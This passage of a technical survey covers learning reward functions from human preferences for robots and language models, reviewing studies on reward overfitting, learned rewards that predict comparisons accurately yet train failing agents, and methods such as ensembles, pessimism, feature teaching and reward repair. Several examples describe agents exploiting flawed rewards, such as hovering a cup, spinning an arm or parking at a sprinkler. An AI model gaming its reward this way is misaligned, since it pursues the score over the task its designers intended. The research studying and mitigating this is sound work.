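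The comparison favours the method because the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. The comparison also measured only how well the learned rewards ranked individual states, and the arm did not plan any motions with them.

Twelve people then taught the system how stove heat should affect distance from the stove, and how a utensil's sharpness should affect distance from a person, answering 100 questions about each. They rated how well the features matched their preferences on a scale from 4 to 28. The original features averaged 12.3, while the calibrated versions averaged 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the improvement came in the first 25 answers.

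The participants also disagreed about how context should affect the robot's behaviour. Seven gave much the same general rule for the stove, but one wanted the robot's hand kept outside a fixed circle however hot the stove was, and another wanted more distance from a hotter stove unless the robot was holding a spatula. A single temperature rule written by a designer would have been wrong for some of them.

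In the simulations with continuous values, the learned features did not fully capture that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues think this is because randomly chosen questions rarely cover such cases. The method also needs an understandable feature to start from and a state that includes the relevant context, such as the stove's temperature.

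### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Designers who set the weights by hand can also fit a reward too closely to the learner they test it with. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that the true measure of a task often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that almost never succeeds by chance learns little from such a measure, so experts usually write a reward that also scores intermediate steps, and adjust it by trial and error until the agent behaves well.

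People who write rewards by hand risk ending up with a reward that works only for one algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that this overfitting can happen, and found evidence of it when they observed experts designing rewards. Such a reward can fail the retraining test even if the task and scene stay the same, because the learning algorithm or its settings have changed.

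They also found that experts tend to judge each action in each state separately, although reinforcement learning maximises total reward. Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot 5 points for setting the cup down at its destination, which ends the task, and half a point for every second the cup is within ten centimetres of it. Each score seems reasonable, because arriving earns more than being close. But a robot that holds the cup just above the desk for 20 seconds earns 10 points before setting it down, and it earns more the longer it delays. The features in this reward are relevant and the robot measures them correctly, but the designer has still specified the wrong task.

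## Why accurate preference predictions can still produce bad behaviour

A designer can read a hand-written reward and may notice that it encourages hovering, but nobody can read thousands of network parameters that way. Researchers therefore usually check a reward network's predictions on comparisons held back from training. If the network gets 97% right, it will probably also predict the person's answers about other motions from the same source.

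However, a planner searches every motion the robot can make for the one with the highest score. Suppose the true reward of an ordinary desk crossing is about −2, and the network's scores for such crossings are accurate to within 0.1. One motion that nobody has compared flings the cup across the room. Its true reward is −50, but the network scores it +8. The held-back comparisons include no flung cups, so this error does not lower the network's measured accuracy. But +8 is the highest score of any motion, so a planner that searches well enough will fling the cup.

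Scores that are too low do much less harm than scores that are too high. If the network gives −50 to a harmless motion, the robot avoids it and loses little, as long as it has other good motions to choose from. Optimisation therefore tends to find motions that the network scores too high, and these are often motions for which it had no data.

### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues tested whether this happens even when the conditions for learning are good. They used three simulated tasks that already had a reward function. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

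A program answered every comparison according to the true reward, which the learner never saw, so the preferences contained no mistakes. Tien and colleagues produced trajectories ranging from good to bad by replacing between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They trained the reward network on all 52,326 pairs from 324 of these trajectories and tested it on all 1,770 pairs from 60 others. They then froze the network and trained agents using its output as the reward.

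| Task | Held-back comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The agents failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because the training algorithm couldn't maximise it. Tien and colleagues checked this by using the learned reward to score both these agents and agents trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the agents trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0, while those trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4, despite being much more successful at the task. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

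More data helped in only some cases. In the feeding task, the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.603 with 52,326. In itch scratching, it went from zero to 0.013.

The failure also did not occur in every case. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward broadly agreed with the true one when they used 7,140 or more comparisons. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

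### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance from the mouth, −|x|. The network learned something closer to −x.

| Position of the spoon | Distance penalty, −\|x\| | Learned version, −x |
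|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two formulas agree on every trajectory that stays in front of the face, so comparing those trajectories cannot distinguish them, just as no question in the original scene could distinguish the laptop from the mug. An agent that maximises the learned formula moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

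In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose this weight is 0.1 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 2, the mistake adds at most 0.2 to any score and rarely changes a ranking. But an arm spinning at a speed of 50 gains 5 points, which may be more than it could gain by reaching the target. The network correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target, so checking only those two cases would not have revealed the mistake.

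### Irrelevant inputs, mistaken answers and hidden causes

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the size of the motor torques and the distance from the arm's tip to the target. The network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, the agents did far better, and each distractor they left in made the results worse. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

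Larger networks did not reliably solve the problem either. Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping and is zero for equivalent rewards. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour (0.210 against 0.233 for a smaller network) but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

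Tien and colleagues also simulated several kinds of imperfect user, such as one who answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The networks' accuracy on held-back data stayed high, but the agents' performance fell sharply. The Bradley–Terry user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, but even these few errors made the agents considerably worse. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-back data produced worse agents than networks that had less training data and 98.5% accuracy, so choosing the most accurate network can lead to a worse agent.

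In another experiment, the feeding robot could not observe the food. Agents trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, because they could learn to keep the spoon steady without seeing the food. When the reward network couldn't observe the food either, success fell to 4%, compared with 97% for a network that could. The agents moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Many of the answers had depended on spilled food, and a network with no information about food attributed them partly to joint angles and motor commands. This is omitted-variable bias again, in a model without a hand-written feature list. Sensors that let an agent do a task may therefore not provide enough information to learn its reward.

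### The feature that rescued itch scratching

A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, the point of contact has moved far enough since the last contact, and the force does not exceed a limit. The network received all the measurements needed to determine this, including the tool's previous position and force. The agents still did not learn to scratch when Tien and colleagues gave the network more comparisons, increased its capacity, removed the distractors and kept the answers free of mistakes.

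They then added one hand-written input that indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch. Performance improved drastically, and the agents' behaviour stayed closer to the training data.

Tien and colleagues suspect that a network tends to learn patterns that involve few variables and hold throughout a trajectory. For example, being near the itch goes with a higher reward at almost every moment. Force and movement matter only in combination, and only while the tool is touching the right spot. A network can represent this rule, but training on comparisons of whole trajectories does little to steer it towards the rule when a simpler pattern predicts the preferences almost as well.

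This result is probably the strongest evidence in the study for hand-written features, but the indicator was unusually helpful. The task's true reward contains a term for scratching that depends on the same measurements, so the researchers had in effect given the network part of the true reward. They could do this because somebody had already defined a scratch, which nobody had done for a backflip. The experiment supports having a designer code the events that are easy to define but hard to learn, and using people's choices to determine how much those events matter.

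### Training a second agent on the same reward

The agents in these experiments learned from a reward that was already frozen. McKinney and colleagues instead started with agents that had trained alongside their reward networks and applied the retraining test. They call the original agent the sampler because it produces the clips for comparison, and they call the new agent the relearner.

In HalfCheetah, every reward network received 2,000 synthetic comparisons, and only the sampler's training time varied, from one million to eight million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents trained on each reward.

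Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With eight million training steps, most of the clips showed a robot that already ran well, whereas with one million they covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network in the longer runs overfitted to skilled running and learned little about the transition from bad behaviour to good. A relearner starts by moving at random, so it needs guidance on poor behaviour, for which the network had few comparisons.

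This may also explain why Tien and colleagues had more success with the same kind of robot. They deliberately included behaviour at every level of skill, from expert to random. The experiments differed in other ways too, but both suggest that the range of behaviour people compare matters at least as much as the number of comparisons.

Longer sampler training did not cause the same problem in a 10-by-10 grid world, perhaps because an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails completely. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and rewards were simple, so the causes of failure may differ in harder tasks.

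### The same gap in language models

Reward models for language models score written responses instead of motions, and recent studies have found a similar gap between accuracy and results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the test scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results from best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model chose among 16 finished responses. The scores were a much poorer guide to results from reinforcement learning, which was tested with 17 reward models. Low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but some of the highest-scoring reward models also did badly, especially when their base model differed from that of the language model being trained. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models whose accuracies differed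 by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Training with one steadily improved a language model, while training with the other made its performance collapse, even though the reward kept rising in both cases. Across all the reward models used for training in the study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the final results. A measure that also checked the reward models' written reasons had a much higher correlation (0.92 to 0.96), but Lai and colleagues designed it themselves and had trained some of the reward models to do well on it. A reward model can also produce poor results without being exploited. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives almost the same score to every response the language model is likely to produce.

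### When low error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when a small average error in the learned reward guarantees good behaviour. They measure the error on each step as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and average it over the training distribution. They then ask how much true reward an agent could lose by following the best policy under the learned reward instead of the best policy under the true reward.

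Their positive result is that, if every possible step has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error keeps the agent's loss within any limit the designer is willing to accept. If ε is the average error and p is the probability of the rarest step, the error on any single step is at most ε/p, since a larger one would push the average above ε. The agent may overrate its own policy by that much per step and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most 2ε/p per step.

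This guarantee can require a very small average error. If there are 10,000 possible steps and all are equally likely, p is 0.0001. Keeping the loss below 10% of the reward range per step then requires an average error below 0.0005% of that range. Real environments have far more possible steps, and some of them almost never appear in the data.

The negative result is that, for a given average error, some data distributions allow a learned reward with that error to produce a bad policy. Suppose the steps in flinging the cup make up one in a thousand of the steps in the data. A learned reward can match the true reward on all other steps and give the flinging steps the highest possible score. Its average error is at most 0.1% of the reward range, but flinging the cup is now an optimal policy. Collecting more examples of flung cups would fix this case, but a large environment has many ways to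 behave badly. If a thousand bad policies have no steps in common, at least one accounts for at most a thousandth of the data, however the designer collects it.

The negative result proves that, in the worst case, a reward with low error can be harmful, but it does not establish how often training will produce such a reward. The experiments by Tien and colleagues show that training can produce one in ordinary benchmark tasks. Accuracy on comparisons is also a weaker check than the theorem's error measure, because a network can rank two motions correctly and still be badly wrong about the difference in their rewards.

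### Asking about the agent's new behaviour

One remedy is to keep asking the person to compare clips while the agent trains. Once the arm starts flinging cups, the person sees clips of it and chooses the alternatives, so the network learns to score flinging lower. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, agents did poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons of the agent's own behaviour. After training a reward and an agent on their original comparisons, they repeated the following steps 50 times. They recorded ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared these with one another and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the agent. The reward network's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and a different schedule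 might have worked better.

McKinney and colleagues trained their samplers with fresh comparisons throughout, but the frozen rewards still often failed to train new agents. This points to a more basic limit, which is that fresh comparisons correct the reward in the states the current agent visits, and a new agent may visit others.

Developers can also make better use of comparisons people have already made. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly refits a language model's reward model during training. Each time, it gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current language model is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat without new comparisons. But reweighting can't help if the existing comparisons include nothing like the agent's new behaviour.

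### Averaging several networks

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of networks can reduce errors on unfamiliar behaviour, where the networks tend to disagree. If their errors on an unfamiliar step are independent and typically about 4 points, the average of five networks' scores will typically be wrong by about 1.8 points. Averaging therefore makes an absurdly high score less likely.

McKinney and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid world with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room, so the samplers rarely visited the outside one and the comparisons contained little information about it. Single networks sometimes gave very high scores to places in the outside room. Some agents retrained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. Every agent retrained on the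 average of five networks did at least as well as its sampler.

The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit. However, averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If every training trajectory approaches the mouth from the front, all five networks may learn to favour moving the spoon backwards, and their average will have the same fault.

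### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

If the danger lies outside the training data, the designer could penalise the agent for leaving it. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator network to distinguish the reward's training data from the behaviour of agents that had learned from the reward. They used its output to estimate how far a new agent had departed from the data, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, and performance got worse. The discriminator stayed fixed while the agent trained, so the agent could exploit the discriminator's errors as well as the reward network's.

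Developers of language models commonly use a related penalty, which grows as the new policy's behaviour departs from that of a reference policy. If actions have predictable effects, the best policy under this penalty produces trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) ∝ P₀(ξ) exp(R̂(ξ)/λ),

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy, R̂ is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this turns the evaluation of a policy into an exponentially weighted prediction problem, so the network's average error can be a poor guide.

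Suppose the reference policy flings the cup once in a thousand attempts, and the network scores this 10 points above everything else. With λ = 1, the exponential multiplies the relative probability of flinging by about 22,000, so the new policy flings the cup 96% of the time. With λ = 5, this falls to 0.7%, but the stronger penalty would also limit a rare motion that was actually better just as much. Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that the kind of problem they identified persists under penalties like this one.

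A more principled approach is to plan for the worst reward consistent with the answers, as the cautious robot in inverse reward design does. If the network's estimate is −2 ± 0.1 for an ordinary crossing and +8 ± 20 for flinging the cup, the worst cases are −2.1 and −12, so the robot makes the ordinary crossing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why such pessimism needs less data. An agent that acts on its best estimates needs good data on every policy, because it might overrate any of them, whereas a pessimistic agent can match any policy that the data cover well, even if the data on other policies are poor.

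Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind for comparisons between trajectories. Their algorithm fits a reward to the answers, keeps a set of rewards that fit almost as well, and chooses a policy that does well across the whole set. It can match any target policy that the data cover, using a manageable number of comparisons. Zhan and colleagues also proved that some such coverage is necessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the individual steps of a good policy, whereas earlier analyses often required coverage of whole trajectories.

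These theorems are compatible with the failed penalty in Tien and colleagues' experiment. The guarantees require a set of plausible rewards that includes the true one and a planner that can find the worst case in that set, and a single discriminator provides neither. A large network's uncertainty estimates may also be wrong for unfamiliar behaviour, which is where the robot needs them most.

### Ranking trajectories to break a false pattern

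Sometimes a learner can't collect new behaviour and must choose its questions from a fixed set of recordings. To study this case, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks, each with a misleading pattern in the data. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, and in successful recordings it stops at the goal. A network may therefore reward still water, and an agent can earn that reward by standing still anywhere. In another task, the agent must pick up a key, and most of the keys in training are yellow.

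The IMPEC method keeps a sorted list of trajectories. It picks the new trajectory whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward, then finds that place through comparisons with trajectories already there. With a list of 30, this takes about five comparisons if each one halves the remaining range. The new trajectory's place then shows how it compares with all 30.

IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In a task with lava, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and the ordinary method 8.7, mainly because fewer of IMPEC's training runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence is weak, because each result came from only five runs and the p-values ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. In a larger test with 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.08). Volume removal and ordinary information gain, which choose one pair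 at a time, were often no better than picking pairs at random.

The ordinary method became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 pairs that IMPEC started with. IMPEC also used another 150 questions to sort its list, so it used about a fifth as many human answers as the ordinary method.

Sorting also makes IMPEC sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the error rate fairly low in their experiments. Because IMPEC works only with existing recordings, it cannot distinguish still water from reaching the goal if the agent stops only at the goal in those recordings.

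## Teaching features separately and repairing hand-written rewards

Even when a program chooses its comparisons well, it still has to learn from the answers which properties of a path matter to the user and how much they matter. With a fixed list of features, the answers can change only the weights, while a reward network has to learn both the relevant properties and their importance from the same answers.

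On one view, both schools make the same mistake of using one kind of evidence to learn both the features and their weights. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* argues that people should first teach each feature with input meant for that purpose, and only then give the demonstrations, corrections or comparisons that determine the weights.

When a user chooses between whole trajectories, the answer combines everything they care about, whereas a lesson about the laptop concerns only the laptop. The lesson can also cover positions that no sensible path passes through, such as directly above the keyboard, where a reward network may have no data. A feature can also stay useful when the weights change. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants a favourite mug carried close to the table in case the robot drops it. On another day, steam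 from a meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the user wants the mug kept well above the table. Height matters on both days, and only its weight changes. The itch-scratching robot also fits this view, since it learned the task only after researchers gave its reward network a "scratch" input.

But teaching features also takes the user's time, and a network given enough varied choices might learn the same features without that teaching. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether teaching features separately is worthwhile.

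### Asking which feature decided the choice

The smallest change is to add a second question to each comparison. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu and colleagues ask people which of two simulated drives they prefer, and then which feature most influenced their choice. The robot still has a fixed list of features and a linear reward.

The second answer needs its own choice model. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. For paths A and B, the probability of naming feature i is

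P(i) ∝ exp(β |wᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))|).

This can provide information that comparisons alone cannot. When the laptop and the mug stood side by side, no comparison in that scene could distinguish weights of (−1, −2, 0) from (−1, 0, −2). With β = 1, a user with the first set of weights names the laptop with probability 0.72, and a user with the second names it with probability 0.10. If the user names the laptop, the probability of the first set rises from 0.50 to 0.88, even if the mug stays where it is.

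Basu and colleagues tested the method in simulation with seven driving features and up to 40 questions. The two-part questions produced more accurate weights than comparisons alone, for simulated users who never made mistakes and for those with realistic levels of error. In a small pilot study, real people made more consistent comparisons when they had to name a feature. Their estimated β was 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone. At these values, a person would pick the better of two drives whose rewards differ by half a point 94% of the time, instead of 69%. This may be partly because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

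Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. The researchers learned one reward from each set of answers and used each reward to plan drives for ten test scenes. Participants preferred the drive based on the two-part questions 74% of the time. This is better evidence than accuracy on held-back comparisons, because people judged behaviour that the robot had planned from the learned reward. But the study does not show that the method saves effort, because each question in that method had two parts.

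Some users won't know which feature decided their choice. In simulation, letting them answer "I don't know" improved the learned weights. The results became much worse when the program also predicted those answers while choosing its questions, and Basu and colleagues suspect that the volume-removal score was part of the cause.

The method needs features that an ordinary user can understand, and it can't discover new ones. If a user objects to coffee being above the notebook and no existing feature covers that, the user has to name the wrong feature or decline to answer.

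### One learned feature beside four written ones

A neural network can supply a feature that a hand-written list lacks. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz and colleagues keep four hand-coded driving features, for lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car, and add a fifth that a small network computes. The reward is still a weighted sum of the features.

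Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, which the researchers used to fit the network and adjust all five weights. The drivers then answered a standard set of another 75 comparisons as a test. The extra feature improved predictive accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features already predicted best.

The planned drives were almost identical for nearly everyone with only the four written features, but differed more from driver to driver with the fifth. This supports the suspicion that earlier participants seemed to agree about driving partly because the features were too coarse to show their differences.

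Katz and colleagues' network learned its feature from the same comparisons that determined the weights. This feature blended heading, speed and collision avoidance, so it was harder to interpret than the original four. The network received the distance between the cars but not which was in front, so it scored being ahead and being behind equally. Adding another input fixed this for one driver but did not have the same effect for everyone. The other car followed the same route in every question, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence of transfer to other scenes.

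### Showing a feature by moving the arm

Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the method in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, uses the feature traces described earlier. To teach closeness to the laptop, the user starts each trace directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and gives several traces in different directions and from different heights.

The program assumes that the feature steadily weakens along the trace, so the earlier of any two states should have the higher value. It trains a network to make these orderings probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 31 states, the average in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650. Many of these pairs carry nearly the same information, but an ordinary comparison provides only one pair. A second part of the loss encourages all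 the traces to have similar starting values and similar ending values. If a trace starts at only half the feature's maximum strength, the user can enter a percentage.

The robot can ask for traces when it has no features, or when its existing features don't explain a correction. It detects the second case from a low estimate of β, learns the missing feature, and then uses the same correction to estimate the feature's weight.

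On a real seven-jointed arm, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person. The network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

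The researchers measured error over 10,000 states spread across the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data. The reward learned by Feature Expansive Reward Learning was closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and its planned motions earned more true reward across 100 pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001). When the robot started with no features, the network planned equally good motions for a reward with one simple feature, but teaching features separately gave better results for rewards with two or three (p = 0.0097).

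This is good evidence for the divided approach, with two reservations. The rival network learned from demonstrations, so the experiment did not test learning from choices. The researchers also had trouble training a feature on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up spurious correlations between them, so they gave the network only one or the other, depending on the feature. A person still had to choose the relevant inputs, which is part of what the method is supposed to do.

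Twelve people, most with technical backgrounds, then taught three features in a simulator because the pandemic prevented them from using the real arm. With ten traces per feature, their results were much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. Several found it frustrating to drag a three-dimensional arm with a mouse.

When the robot lacked only one feature, having a novice teach it still led to a more accurate reward than the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When novices taught all the features, the method had no reliable advantage. Using expert demonstrations favoured the network, but the result suggests that errors in several taught features can cancel the benefit of teaching them separately.

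The participants also knew which features to teach, but a user at home might not. Some features are hard to demonstrate even if the user can name them. The researchers mention comfort, which is too abstract, and strict limits, which have no gradual change to trace. Like the context-calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, the method works best when the user can think about one property at a time.

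### Asking which motions are alike

People may be able to recognise similar behaviour without listing the features that make it similar. In SIRL, they see three trajectories and pick the two that are most alike. They may judge two paths to be alike because both avoid a laptop, even if one goes left and the other right. They may also judge two nearly identical paths to be different if only one passes over the laptop.

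A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves the lists for similar trajectories closer together. If d is the squared distance between two lists, a and b are the similar pair and c is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0),

plus the same expression with a and b swapped. Suppose the margin α is 1, d(a, b) is 0.4 and d(a, c) is 0.9. The first part of the loss is then 0.5, and it reaches zero only when c is at least 1 further from a than b is. Once the network has learned the lists, the robot fits a separate reward on top of them for each person or situation, using ordinary comparisons.

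Bobu and colleagues first simulated the answers to similarity questions for a small grid world and a robot arm, each with four true features. They built 20 new rewards on the learned lists and checked how well each predicted held-back comparisons. After 1,000 questions, SIRL did better than every alternative in both settings. After only 100, its rewards for the arm predicted no better than chance.

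One of the alternatives, which learned its lists from comparisons made under other rewards, often did worse than a network with random starting parameters. Bobu and colleagues think it had learned patterns that only correlated with those earlier preferences, and that these patterns interfered with learning new preferences. This directly supports the claim that choices are a poor way to teach features, at least with the amounts of data in this test.

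In the user study, ten people answered 100 similarity questions each, and the researchers pooled the answers to train one representation. Each person then answered 100 comparisons for an assigned situation, such as a smoky kitchen in which the arm should stay high above the table. Rewards built on SIRL's representation predicted their choices better than rewards that started from a random network (p = 0.025). The advantage remained for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.043), so the representation worked for new users as well as different preferences.

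However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Everyone worked with the same scene and the same two features, which the researchers had explained in advance, so the study did not test a new task. It also measured only predictions, not planned motions. Some participants struggled when one pair of paths matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which feature mattered more. Similarity questions may therefore not completely separate learning the features from learning how much each one matters.

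A thousand questions is a lot for one household, though many users could share the work. Answering that many would be hard to justify for someone who will teach the robot only one reward.

### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

A designer can often write a reward that is mostly right but has a loophole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps that reward and uses people's choices only to correct it. In its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, the new reward is r₀ + g, where r₀ is the designer's reward and g is a correction that a neural network computes for each step.

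The method also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few demonstrations. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask a person to compare its trajectories with those of the reference policy.
3. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

The loss has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref(r₀ + g) + λ₁ · mean[g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(ξ₊)²].

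The first is the usual loss for comparisons, applied to the corrected reward. The second covers pairs that the designer's reward ranked correctly, and keeps the correction small on both trajectories. The third covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction small on the preferred trajectory, ξ₊. The network therefore tends to fix a wrong ranking by lowering the score of the worse trajectory instead of raising the score of the better one.

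In the cup example, suppose the designer wrote only −1 per metre and forgot the laptop, so path A scores −1.0 and path B scores −1.6, but the user picks path B. Lowering A by 2 points or raising B by 2 points would give the user's choice the same probability, 0.80. Suppose a third path, 1.2 metres long, avoids the laptop on the other side. Nobody has compared it with the others, and the correction leaves its score at −1.2. The robot takes this third path if the network has lowered A, but keeps to path B if the network has raised B to +0.4.

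This approach assumes the designer's harmful mistakes are mostly scores that are too high. In case they are not, the last two terms weaken as the corrected policy produces more pairs that the original reward ranks correctly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which maximising the written reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
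|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Gives points for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging onto a motorway | Scores average speed, so the controlled cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

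After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, repair matched a reward network that learned from scratch. With nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in each of those three tasks, and no alternative was ever significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun. The final policies did better than the reference policies in all four tasks.

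The tomato task shows how the other methods failed. After 1,800 comparisons, a network learning from scratch had learned that visiting more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every step onto a tomato square. The agent then stayed on one square, although only the first visit waters the plant. Another method corrected the hand-written reward but compared only the agent's own trajectories. These all headed for the sprinkler, so the network learned to reward the tomatoes along the way and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. The reference policy provided the contrast these comparisons lacked, but repair was still less stable and less successful without the two extra loss terms.

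Results were largely unchanged when the reference policy was randomly initialised, which makes one easy to obtain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free judgements of regret and comparisons of every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce. It does not guarantee that the trained policy is the best possible. Once the agent beats the reference policy and the written reward also ranks it higher, the comparisons may give the network no signal for further improvement.

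Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also applied the retraining test in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. New policies trained on the frozen repaired rewards came close to the best achievable performance, unlike many of the relearners in McKinney and colleagues' experiments. Training them for longer than the policies used during repair left performance the same or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made it worse in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. A reward that needs this precaution still has faults that more thorough optimisation can expose. None of these tests used the reward in a new environment.

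A program, rather than people, answered every comparison using the true reward and the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer covered a whole trajectory, or up to a third of one in the insulin task. The method needed fewer comparisons than its rivals, but still many. At ten seconds per answer, one round of the pandemic task would take a person more than 17 hours. In the tomato task, the method's performance fell when the researchers made the answers noisier, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

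Repair can work even when the written reward is badly wrong, but the reward has to contain some information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, repair did not reach near-optimal performance. They expect learning from scratch to work better for a task such as the backflip, where nobody has a useful reward to start from.

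## Reusing preferences and reward models on new tasks

A family that wants a robot to carry coffee will probably also want it to water plants, pack bags and wipe tables. Few people would teach features or answer a hundred comparisons for each task. One response is to train the robot on many tasks, so that it learns what people's preferences about them have in common and starts the next task with some idea of what the user wants.

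### Why the tasks need something in common

Suppose the user has answered questions about coffee and now asks the robot to water some plants beside a wireless router. None of the answers concerned watering cans. If D stands for those answers, R₁ for the coffee reward and R₂ for the watering reward, the probability of each watering reward is

P(R₂ | D) = Σ P(R₂ | R₁) P(R₁ | D),

where the sum runs over the possible coffee rewards. More questions about coffee can make the robot surer of R₁, but they do not provide P(R₂ | R₁), which links the two tasks.

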